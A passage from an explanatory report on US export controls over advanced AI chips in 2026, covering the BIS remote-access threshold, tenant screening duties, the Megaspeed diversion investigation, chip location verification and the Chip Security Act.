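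Meanwhile, the US government attached many of the abandoned rule's customer-screening requirements to individual licences and to agreements with particular countries, including some in the Middle East, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). So by early 2026 a large supplier might already have had to screen its customers' customers for one project but not for another. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026, made such screening a general expectation.

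### The threshold in the new section 744.24

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the relevant chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the EAR's standing exceptions to licence requirements do not apply.

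Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti and the Central African Republic among the embargoed countries, but China is the one that matters commercially. (US officials now write "Super Intelligence" for AI in their rules because of an executive order, so quotations from the rule can sound more dramatic than they are.)

An H100, the Nvidia chip that came before the H200 and has the same processing speed, has a TPP of 15,832. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

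12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so a tenant with 757 of them is just below it, and a tenant with 758 is over by 656 TPP. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
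| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

At an assumed $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million. They would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about one megawatt before cooling, at roughly 10 kilowatts per server. In 2025, BIS had told exporters to look more closely at facilities ten times that size. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low. The *AI Diffusion Rule* would have let a customer buy more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

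A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to do serious research without anyone needing a licence under this section, but nowhere near enough to compete with the leading developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. But V3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, and the leading developers now train on vastly larger clusters.

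The threshold applies to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. If the Malaysian operator has 5,000 H100s, it is below the threshold when it rents 700 of them to its Chinese-owned tenant and above it when it rents 800. Once it is above, on the wording that the law firms report, a supplier that knows about the tenant needs a licence to send that data centre even one more controlled server, whoever is going to use it. The supplier must also take account of chips it didn't sell, so a distributor with an order for 300 H100s has to find out whether the operator already rents 500 others, bought elsewhere, to Chinese companies.

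Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer to whether an operator must combine the computing power it rents to separate restricted customers. When two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, the operator is well below the threshold if they are counted separately, but slightly above it if they are counted together. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so it alone does not distinguish a tenant that has 758 chips for a weekend from one that has them for three years.

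The section also does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review observes, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. This rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia from renting them in Virginia without one. That makes some sense, since US authorities can more easily watch and shut down a data centre in Virginia, but it is an odd result for a rule about who gets the computing power.

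### Linked data centres and the rented quarter

BIS counts a tenant's access across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a large tenant among them. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a purely digital connection is enough. If an operator puts 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand and lets the tenant use them as a single pool, the total is 800. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' computing capacity separate from the rest.

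Splitting the work among unconnected operators looks harder to stop. A Chinese company could rent 7,500 H100s, 750 from each of ten unrelated companies, and apparently none of the ten would need a licence under section 744.24. It could not easily train one large model on them, because training needs fast communication between chips, and connecting the sites closely enough would tend to make them linked. But it could use each site to run a model it had already trained, or for many smaller experiments.

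The Institute for Progress estimates that China could soon be renting a quarter of its AI computing power. If so, renting would add about a third to what Chinese companies would otherwise have, since one quarter is a third of the remaining three quarters. But the figure is a projection, and rental contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to check. How much of this computing power the rule will remove depends on how much of it is rented in large clusters and how many licences BIS grants.

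### The customer's customers

The most demanding part of the rule concerns the data centre's customers, with whom the exporter has no dealings. To show that it lacks knowledge, an exporter must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

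This inquiry should cover more than the licence requirement does. Suppose that a company headquartered in Singapore, with no foreign parent, rents 2,000 H100s, and a Chinese investor holds 15% of its shares. Renting to it does not obviously need a licence under section 744.24, but the operator should still find out about the investor, and the chip seller should make sure that the operator has asked. Law firms describe the scope of the licence requirement differently. Jones Day include companies that persons in the listed countries own or control, while most others mention only headquarters and ultimate parents. Holland & Knight think that BIS may be taking "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. A careful seller will probably assume the broader meaning and turn away some tenants whom the rule does not cover.

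The exporter also has to look beyond ownership, because the licence requirement covers computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company. BIS explains in the preamble that this includes a data centre whose customer has no Chinese connection but trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. The last category is broad. A French software company might rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and sell access to its model worldwide, including to a bank in Shanghai. On a literal reading, a chip seller that knew about the bank would have to consider whether it needs a licence to supply the data centre.

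Suppose the data centre refuses to discuss its tenants, or doesn't know who owns them. Under the old guidance, a seller might have treated this as a warning to look into. BIS now treats it as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", and the seller has to resolve it before going ahead. So if one of the designer's 500 customers won't answer, the designer legally counts as knowing that the customer has a bad tenant, even though it doesn't know this in the ordinary sense. The designer can avoid this only by finding out some other way that the tenants are acceptable.

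This is a sensible way to deal with companies that prefer not to find things out, but it also gives dishonest operators a reason to lie. An operator that says it cannot identify the owner of its largest tenant will lose the sale, but it may get the chips if it invents a harmless owner and supplies convincing documents. A seller who is reasonably deceived is protected because it does not know the truth. This is fair to the seller but does nothing to keep the chips away from the tenant. BIS has not defined "sufficient information", so sellers will have to guess how far they must test the answers they receive.

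### After the sale

The seller is judged on what it knew at the time of the sale, so a lawful sale does not become unlawful if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese tenant. The duty passes to the operator, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale stresses that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, even a company that had no part in importing it. An operator that buys a second-hand data centre in Malaysia may therefore need permission from the US government before it signs a lease with a new tenant.

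Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that, under section 744.24(e), exporters that ship the chips without a licence must in certain circumstances notify recipients that a later restricted use will require authorisation from BIS. An operator that has received this notice can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the rule. The exporter does not have to monitor the data centre for the life of the chips, but it will have to ask again when the operator orders more, as most operators do.

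Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US content. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that companies cannot rely on this rule if they know the product will serve a restricted use under section 744.24, so mixing US chips with foreign equipment doesn't get around the restriction.

### Existing tenants and the exception for recommenders

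Many data centres already had Chinese tenants when the rule came out. A data centre that was supplying them with a "significant volume" of computing power before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate the deadline as 17 February 2027 and warn that the operator must have the licence by then, so applying in time will not be enough. Whether an operator can meet the deadline therefore depends on how fast BIS works. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale think it probably had the 12,000,000 threshold in mind.

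Operators do not need a licence for computing power that they provide only for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. BIS argues that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The operator must report the arrangement, and the system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates new text or images does not qualify.

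The exception makes commercial sense because recommendation is a large part of what Chinese internet companies do abroad, but it is hard to enforce. To claim it, the operator has to vouch that its tenants use the chips exclusively for recommendation. That is among the hardest facts for an operator to establish, because the same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model within a day, and the operator usually cannot see which they are doing. The security argument is also less clear-cut than BIS suggests. BIS names "weaponized disinformation" as one of the dangers of advanced AI, and the systems that decide which posts millions of people see are surely relevant to that.

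### Whether the rule was there all along

BIS announced that part of what the November rule restricted had already needed a licence since 2023, which made an already contentious rule more so.

Since October 2023, the older provision, section 744.23, has required a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Most people took this to mean chips that such a company would receive. BIS now maintains that the phrase has always been broader, and that a shipment is also "for" a Chinese company if that company buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the computing power. BIS advises companies that have broken the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

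The 50% test and the new threshold cover different cases. The table assumes that the supplier knows how much a Chinese-owned tenant will use and that all the chips are H100s.

| Size of data centre | Tenant's use | Licence under section 744.24? | Licence under BIS's reading of section 744.23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 400 chips (40%, 6.3 million TPP) | No | No |
| 1,000 chips | 600 chips (60%, 9.5 million TPP) | No | Yes |
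| 10,000 chips | 3,000 chips (30%, 47.5 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 chips | 6,000 chips (60%, 95 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

The second row is a problem for small operators, since a tenant well below the new threshold can still be an operator's main customer. It also casts doubt on the claim that 12,000,000 TPP is a safe limit. For past sales, legality depends on the 50% test. On BIS's account, the designer in the Malaysian case broke the law if the tenant used most of the operator's chips and the designer knew this when it shipped them in, say, 2024, but not if the tenant used 30%.

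BIS can argue that "for" naturally describes something done on another's behalf. If a data-centre company buys 5,000 chips only because a Chinese client has agreed to rent all of them, it arguably bought them for the client. An exporter that knows about the arrangement is using a third country to supply the client with chips it could not lawfully sell to that client directly.

The history better supports the other side, however. In an opinion of January 2009, BIS advised that the EAR do not cover rented computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 text did not mention remote users or a 50% share, so a company trying to comply could not have found the 50% figure there. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable", and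 National Law Review suggests that they present a new rule as an old one. Even in December 2026, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) said that the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access.

US courts have sometimes refused to let an agency punish people under an interpretation that they could not reasonably have anticipated. This defence would be promising for a seller that relied on the 2009 opinion, but weak if the seller's own emails describe the data centre as a way around the China controls. BIS may get much of what it wants without having to prove its interpretation right, because a supplier that needs dozens of licences from BIS next year will hesitate to challenge it.

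### Whether BIS has the power

Another dispute is whether BIS had the authority to issue the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out a computer does not move any item. WilmerHale observes that BIS appears to be regulating a service that companies outside the United States provide, and that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the statute to remote access through cloud computing. The bill has not become law.

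BIS's request to Congress for this power is not strong evidence that it lacked the power. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, if only to avoid a lawsuit, and bills fail for many reasons unrelated to their merits. The wording of the 2018 statute is better evidence, and it supports some parts of the rule more strongly than others.

BIS has a strong case when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows has a large Chinese tenant, because a physical item crosses a border and US rules have long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Its case is reasonably good when an operator switches existing chips to a restricted tenant, because the statute covers in-country transfers. Opponents can reply that the operator remains the user and is still using the chips to rent out computing power. BIS's case is weakest for arrangements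 that were already running on 19 November. The chips stay where they are, the tenant and the use may also stay the same, and it is hard to find any transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for such services would lift. These difficulties may be why BIS threatens these operators with "future export restrictions", since its power to refuse them more chips is not in serious doubt.

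A court may never decide this, because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's work from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging US agencies. A company would probably have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, or wait for a penalty and contest that. Jones Day's account of 1 December mentions no amendment or lawsuit, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale take it as a sign of disagreement within the government.

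### Can a seller police its buyer's tenants?

Sellers have a fairly good case against the new duty. A chip designer often has no contract with the operator, let alone with the operator's tenants or their customers. The operator may have promised its tenants confidentiality, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information or protection they need. The duty therefore does poorly on two of Porter and colleagues' conditions, achievability and freedom from conflict. A small distributor will find it harder to meet than Nvidia, which can afford dedicated staff to review ownership charts.

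Defenders reply that somebody has to ask, and that the seller is best placed to do it. BIS cannot send inspectors to every data centre. The tenant knows the truth but may have the strongest reason to hide it. The operator can ask, but it makes its money from renting chips, and until November 2026 it faced little legal risk in America if it didn't ask. The seller has leverage because the operator needs its next shipment. When chips are scarce, a seller that makes answers a condition of sale will get them.

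The seller is valuable mainly for its leverage over the operator, because it knows very little that the operator doesn't know better. This supports requiring the seller to make operators screen their tenants and to stop supplying those that refuse, but not holding it responsible for everything the screening misses. The rule mostly follows this distinction. The seller must collect information and act if it gets no answer, while the operator must get the licence when its tenants change. The distinction is less clear for a tenant's customers, like the bank in Shanghai, because neither the seller nor the operator is likely to know much about them.

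If only exporters can question these customers, that is also partly the government's doing. BIS used to have a Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let it vet a data centre in advance and then allow chip shipments without a licence for each one. Holland & Knight report that the November rule abolished it. Under such a programme, an operator answers questions from a single authority that can compare its answers with intelligence. The new rule may leave the operator filling in separate questionnaires for four suppliers, none of which can check whether it told the others the same thing. Advance vetting is slow, and BIS would need far more staff to do it for every data centre that buys advanced chips. But by vetting the few dozen largest, it would probably find out more about them than their suppliers can.

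Asking questions may also weaken a seller's defence if it is later accused of contributing to an abuse, a consequence BIS did not intend. The accuser will want to see the records the seller collected on a data centre's customers. If they show that the largest tenant sells face-search software to police forces, the seller will find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen a wrongful arrest.

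The rule does not oblige it to look for that, though. The designer has to ask who owns the tenant and how many chips the tenant uses. If the tenant in the Malaysian case had been a locally owned Malaysian company with no Chinese customers, it could have rented 5,000 chips, trained the same model and sold it to a security agency in a country not on the list. The designer could have asked everything section 744.24 requires and received honest answers without learning anything about the people who were going to be detained.

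## Chips diverted from their declared destination

Diversion means sending an exported item to a user or place, or using it for a purpose, that nobody declared or authorised. In the Malaysian case, the operator would divert chips if it declared 5,000 for its own data centre and then sent 1,000 on to Shenzhen. It could also divert them within Malaysia by handing the servers to a local company that US rules barred from having them.

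Reselling chips is not in itself diversion. An operator that upgrades its machines can sell the old ones to a Malaysian university, as long as US rules allow that buyer or BIS licenses the sale. Renting is harder to distinguish from diversion, because a Chinese company gets much the same computing power from a rented rack in Malaysia as from a smuggled one in Shenzhen. Unlike smuggling, which was a crime, renting out the rack was lawful on the usual reading of the rules before November 2026, though BIS now partly disputes that reading. American politicians often mention renting and smuggling together, which makes it easy to overestimate how much smuggling there is.

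### How much smuggling there is

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Any such estimate has to start from the cases that reporters and investigators have found and add an allowance for the ones they missed, which makes up most of the total.

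The US government has given a vaguer figure. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. But the smuggling is only alleged, a server's price covers more than its chips, and prosecutors may be counting shipments that never arrived.

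Senator Elizabeth Warren gave a larger number at a Senate hearing in December 2026, when she said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her claim is about Nvidia's sales, many of which were lawful, so it can't serve as an estimate of smuggling.

The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about what the goods were and where they were going. At the same assumed price, that would be roughly 5,300 chips, and it would take about 26 such cases to reach the think tank's middle estimate for a single year.

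In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The men allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination when the servers may have been going somewhere else, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. A court heard the following month that the case involved about $390 million. Prosecutors could pursue the fraud charges under Singapore's own law, and Singapore was still asking suppliers about the separate question of whether the servers fell under US export controls.

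### When the intermediary lies

Suppose a distributor tells a server maker that an order is for Malaysia, and the servers end up in Shanghai. The distributor lied and deserves most of the blame. But it may be a small company with few assets, whose owners can close it and open another within weeks, and punishing it does not bring the chips back.

The server maker's responsibility should depend on how convincing the distributor's lie was. If the distributor had real premises, plausible customers and consistent documents, it is hard to say what the server maker did wrong. If the distributor was two months old and had ordered more machines than its building could power, the server maker had warning signs and should have refused the order. The lie doesn't excuse the server maker in that case, because the duty to check customers exists to catch such lies. In an ordinary damages claim, a later wrongdoer's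 free act can break the causal chain, but it is a poor excuse for a company that had a duty to look out for that wrongdoer.

The trade ministry of Singapore, a transit state, said in February 2025 that it expected American companies such as Nvidia to comply with US export controls and with Singapore's own laws. In other words, the US should enforce its own policy, and Singapore would act against companies that deceived people on its territory. This division of labour seems fair to me, but it only works if the two states share what they know. Singapore says that from July 2025 it asked the US several times for help with its inquiries and received "limited information or assistance", according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*.

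Only the exporting state can tell every supplier at once to stop dealing with a company, which the US does by putting the company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. The state can also require licences for a whole country. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required them for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they file reports, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If the state suspects a buyer but doesn't use these powers, honest suppliers remain free to sell to that buyer.

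### Megaspeed

Critics accuse the US government of this in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in South-East Asia and was Nvidia's largest customer in the region. A Chinese gaming company spun it off in 2023, and Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner that November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later testified that the vetting had covered Megaspeed's engineering, financing, land and power, and its customer commitments, which came from Alibaba. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, a kind of deal that Washington had historically allowed. Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia and Indonesia that June, and the Business Times puts the company's total imports of Nvidia hardware at about $2 billion.

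US authorities suspect that some of the chips went on to China. Bloomberg has reported, based on filings with Chinese regulators, that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang, installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. As of early December 2026, nobody had charged the company with anything.

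The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to investigate Megaspeed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that other agencies had wanted the company on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen".

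Officials also allegedly interfered with the investigation. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

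Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related companies on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. BIS said they posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, and it will probably refuse licences to supply them, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The listing is based on risk and is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted anything.

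### What the delay allowed

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. The Business Times reports that Huang testified this came after a site visit where Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxes. But in November 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, from a company that assembles Nvidia hardware. Teter indicated in testimony that Nvidia might not have told such partners that Megaspeed was on the list. If each chip had the B300's score of 54,000, the shipment's total processing performance (TPP) was about 947 million, nearly 80 times the threshold that BIS later set for remote access.

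Adding the company to the Entity List in the summer of 2025 would have made that shipment unlawful without a licence, whatever Nvidia told its partners. Agencies sometimes have good reason not to list a suspect, since a listing can alert it to an investigation. That reason looks weak here after June 2025, because federal agents had by then questioned the company's chief executive in person.

Nvidia's account was also incomplete. In October 2025 it said publicly that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. It did not mention that it had itself stopped selling to the company. Bloomberg then compared customs records with the number of chips Nvidia said it had seen in Megaspeed's data centres, and found that the subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more. After Bloomberg asked about this, Nvidia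 went to separate warehouses and confirmed that they held Blackwell boards, though an official would not say how many.

A useful way to look for diversion is to subtract the number of chips someone has seen from the number a company has imported, but the difference includes any chips in storage. Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a headline in Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The empty racks are also inconclusive, because someone may have removed the chips or nobody may ever have installed them.

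Nvidia's main defence is that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, when Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an is-informed letter. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, notes that this defence is stronger if Washington had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked Lutnick for a list of every is-informed letter since January 2025. Still, a company can tell that something may be wrong without a letter if it has been asked for its sales records and its own staff have met a customer reluctant to open its boxes.

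### Huang's resignation and return

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day of the Megaspeed listing, after President Trump urged it to.

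Beijing rejects the spying claim, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have not reached a conclusion. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

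The affair gave Jensen Huang a possible motive for not looking too closely at a customer, but it is not evidence that the customer smuggled chips. In a statement for a closed interview with House committees on 1 December, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information. Representative Gregory Meeks, who took part, said afterwards that Jensen Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. On Meeks's account, that contradicts Jensen Huang's earlier public denials, but the account does not identify who diverted the chips.

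### Were recent Chinese models trained on barred chips?

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow companies to export to China. Singh attributes the claim to DePue's own research but does not describe DePue's method or include any reply from the four companies. The claim is therefore an allegation by one outsider, though he knows how laboratories train models.

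If he is right, the companies could have used chips smuggled into China, or they could have rented chips abroad, which US rules mostly allowed at the time. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on chips rented in overseas data centres. To show diversion, an accuser would need evidence of where the chips were, which the finished model is unlikely to provide.

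A similar accusation in 2025 remains unresolved. DeepSeek said it had trained a model on H800 chips, which are weaker than Nvidia's best. A House committee alleged that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through companies in Singapore, but Nvidia said there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Part of this uncertainty would go away if a chip could prove its location. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and measures how long the exchange took. Since the signal had to travel there and back,

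maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from the chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. The table applies the same formula to three response times. Johor is the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and Hainan is an island in the far south of China, about 1,950 kilometres from Singapore.

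| Response time | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could it be in Johor? | Could it be in Hainan? | Could it be in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | Yes | No | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The real limits on distance are tighter than the speed of light implies, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed one up, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Johor unless somebody extracts its key and puts it in a machine near the landmark. A slow reply is much less informative and has to be followed up with an inspection in person, since a congested network can make a chip that really is in Johor take 30 milliseconds to reply.

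The Georgetown research centre CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not always one in Singapore from one in Johor, across a narrow strait.

A location check gets no response from a chip that is switched off, so it would have detected nothing in Megaspeed's warehouses. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. The chips in the Malaysian case would pass every location check because they are in Malaysia.

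### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does some of this. It collects data from servers and uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It works with chips from the H100's generation onwards, but only Blackwell and later chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. On 30 November 2026, when the software covered more than 100,000 chips, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the US to install it. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties for customers that fail to comply, and Nvidia gave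 no start date.

Congress may soon require something similar, though the Chip Security Act has become less strict since it was introduced in May 2025. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required each chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department accept other methods, including periodic audits of the buyer's site.

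Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a dishonest operator would have time to move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is good, and Megaspeed's boxes illustrate it. Audits do have one advantage over signals, since an inspector can count chips that are switched off.

By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, but has passed one every year for half a century.

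### Does being able to check create a duty to check?

US export rules mostly judge a seller on what it knew at the time of sale. This made sense when a seller had no practical way to track its goods afterward. If it can now easily find out that a chip has left Malaysia, that reason for letting it stop checking is much weaker, and a duty to keep checking more easily meets Porter and colleagues' condition that a duty must be achievable.

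In a March 2026 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement eight months after the letter makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia's newer chips.

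Nvidia's objection about security is more serious. It argued in August 2025 that chips should have no back doors or remote "kill switches", because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Software that only reports a chip's location is much less dangerous than a kill switch, but it still gives an American company, and through it the US government, information about a foreign customer's equipment. A customer in Malaysia could reasonably want to know what else the software sends.

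These objections would not rule out a modest duty. A seller that can check cheaply should do so, report chips that have moved or stopped responding without explanation, and stop supplying and repairing machines for the customer until it gets an answer. It should also warn its partners, which Nvidia apparently failed to do in 2025. It cannot be expected to recover the chips, since it has no right to seize them from a warehouse in another country.

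Foster wants to go further, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. The seller or the state could then disable a diverted chip, wherever it was. They could no longer claim to have no control over a chip after its sale, and people harmed by its use could ask them why they had not turned it off.

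## What importing states and data centres undertake

A chip designer can ask who rents its chips and, with newer models, check roughly where they are. The operator of the data centre can walk over to the rack and unplug them. This practical advantage is the main reason for import stewardship, the importer's duty of control, which has three parts:

1. to declare truthfully who will use the item and for what;
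2. to keep the item secure and within that use;
3. to report a change of user or use, and to stop any change that nobody has authorised.

Buyers have long given undertakings like these in trade. In BIS's standard statement for foreign buyers, a company certifies how it will use the goods, promises not to resell them in breach of US rules, and agrees to tell the exporter promptly if its plans change. Keeping to the declared use is harder with chips than with most goods, because a data centre operator can depart from it without moving a single machine, by renting computing power to the wrong customer.

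| Part of the duty | What the operator owes, and to whom | What the importing state may owe, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | An honest account of the use and the tenants, to its supplier and through the supplier to BIS | Confirmation that the buyer and the use are genuine, to the exporting state, if the two have agreed on this |
| Keep secure and within the use | Locked premises and screened tenants, to its supplier under the contract and to BIS under the licence | Working customs checks and export controls, to its own public, and to another state only by agreement |
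| Report or stop a change | An application to BIS before a restricted change of use, and a warning to its supplier | An investigation, to its own public, and news of the result to the exporting state by agreement |

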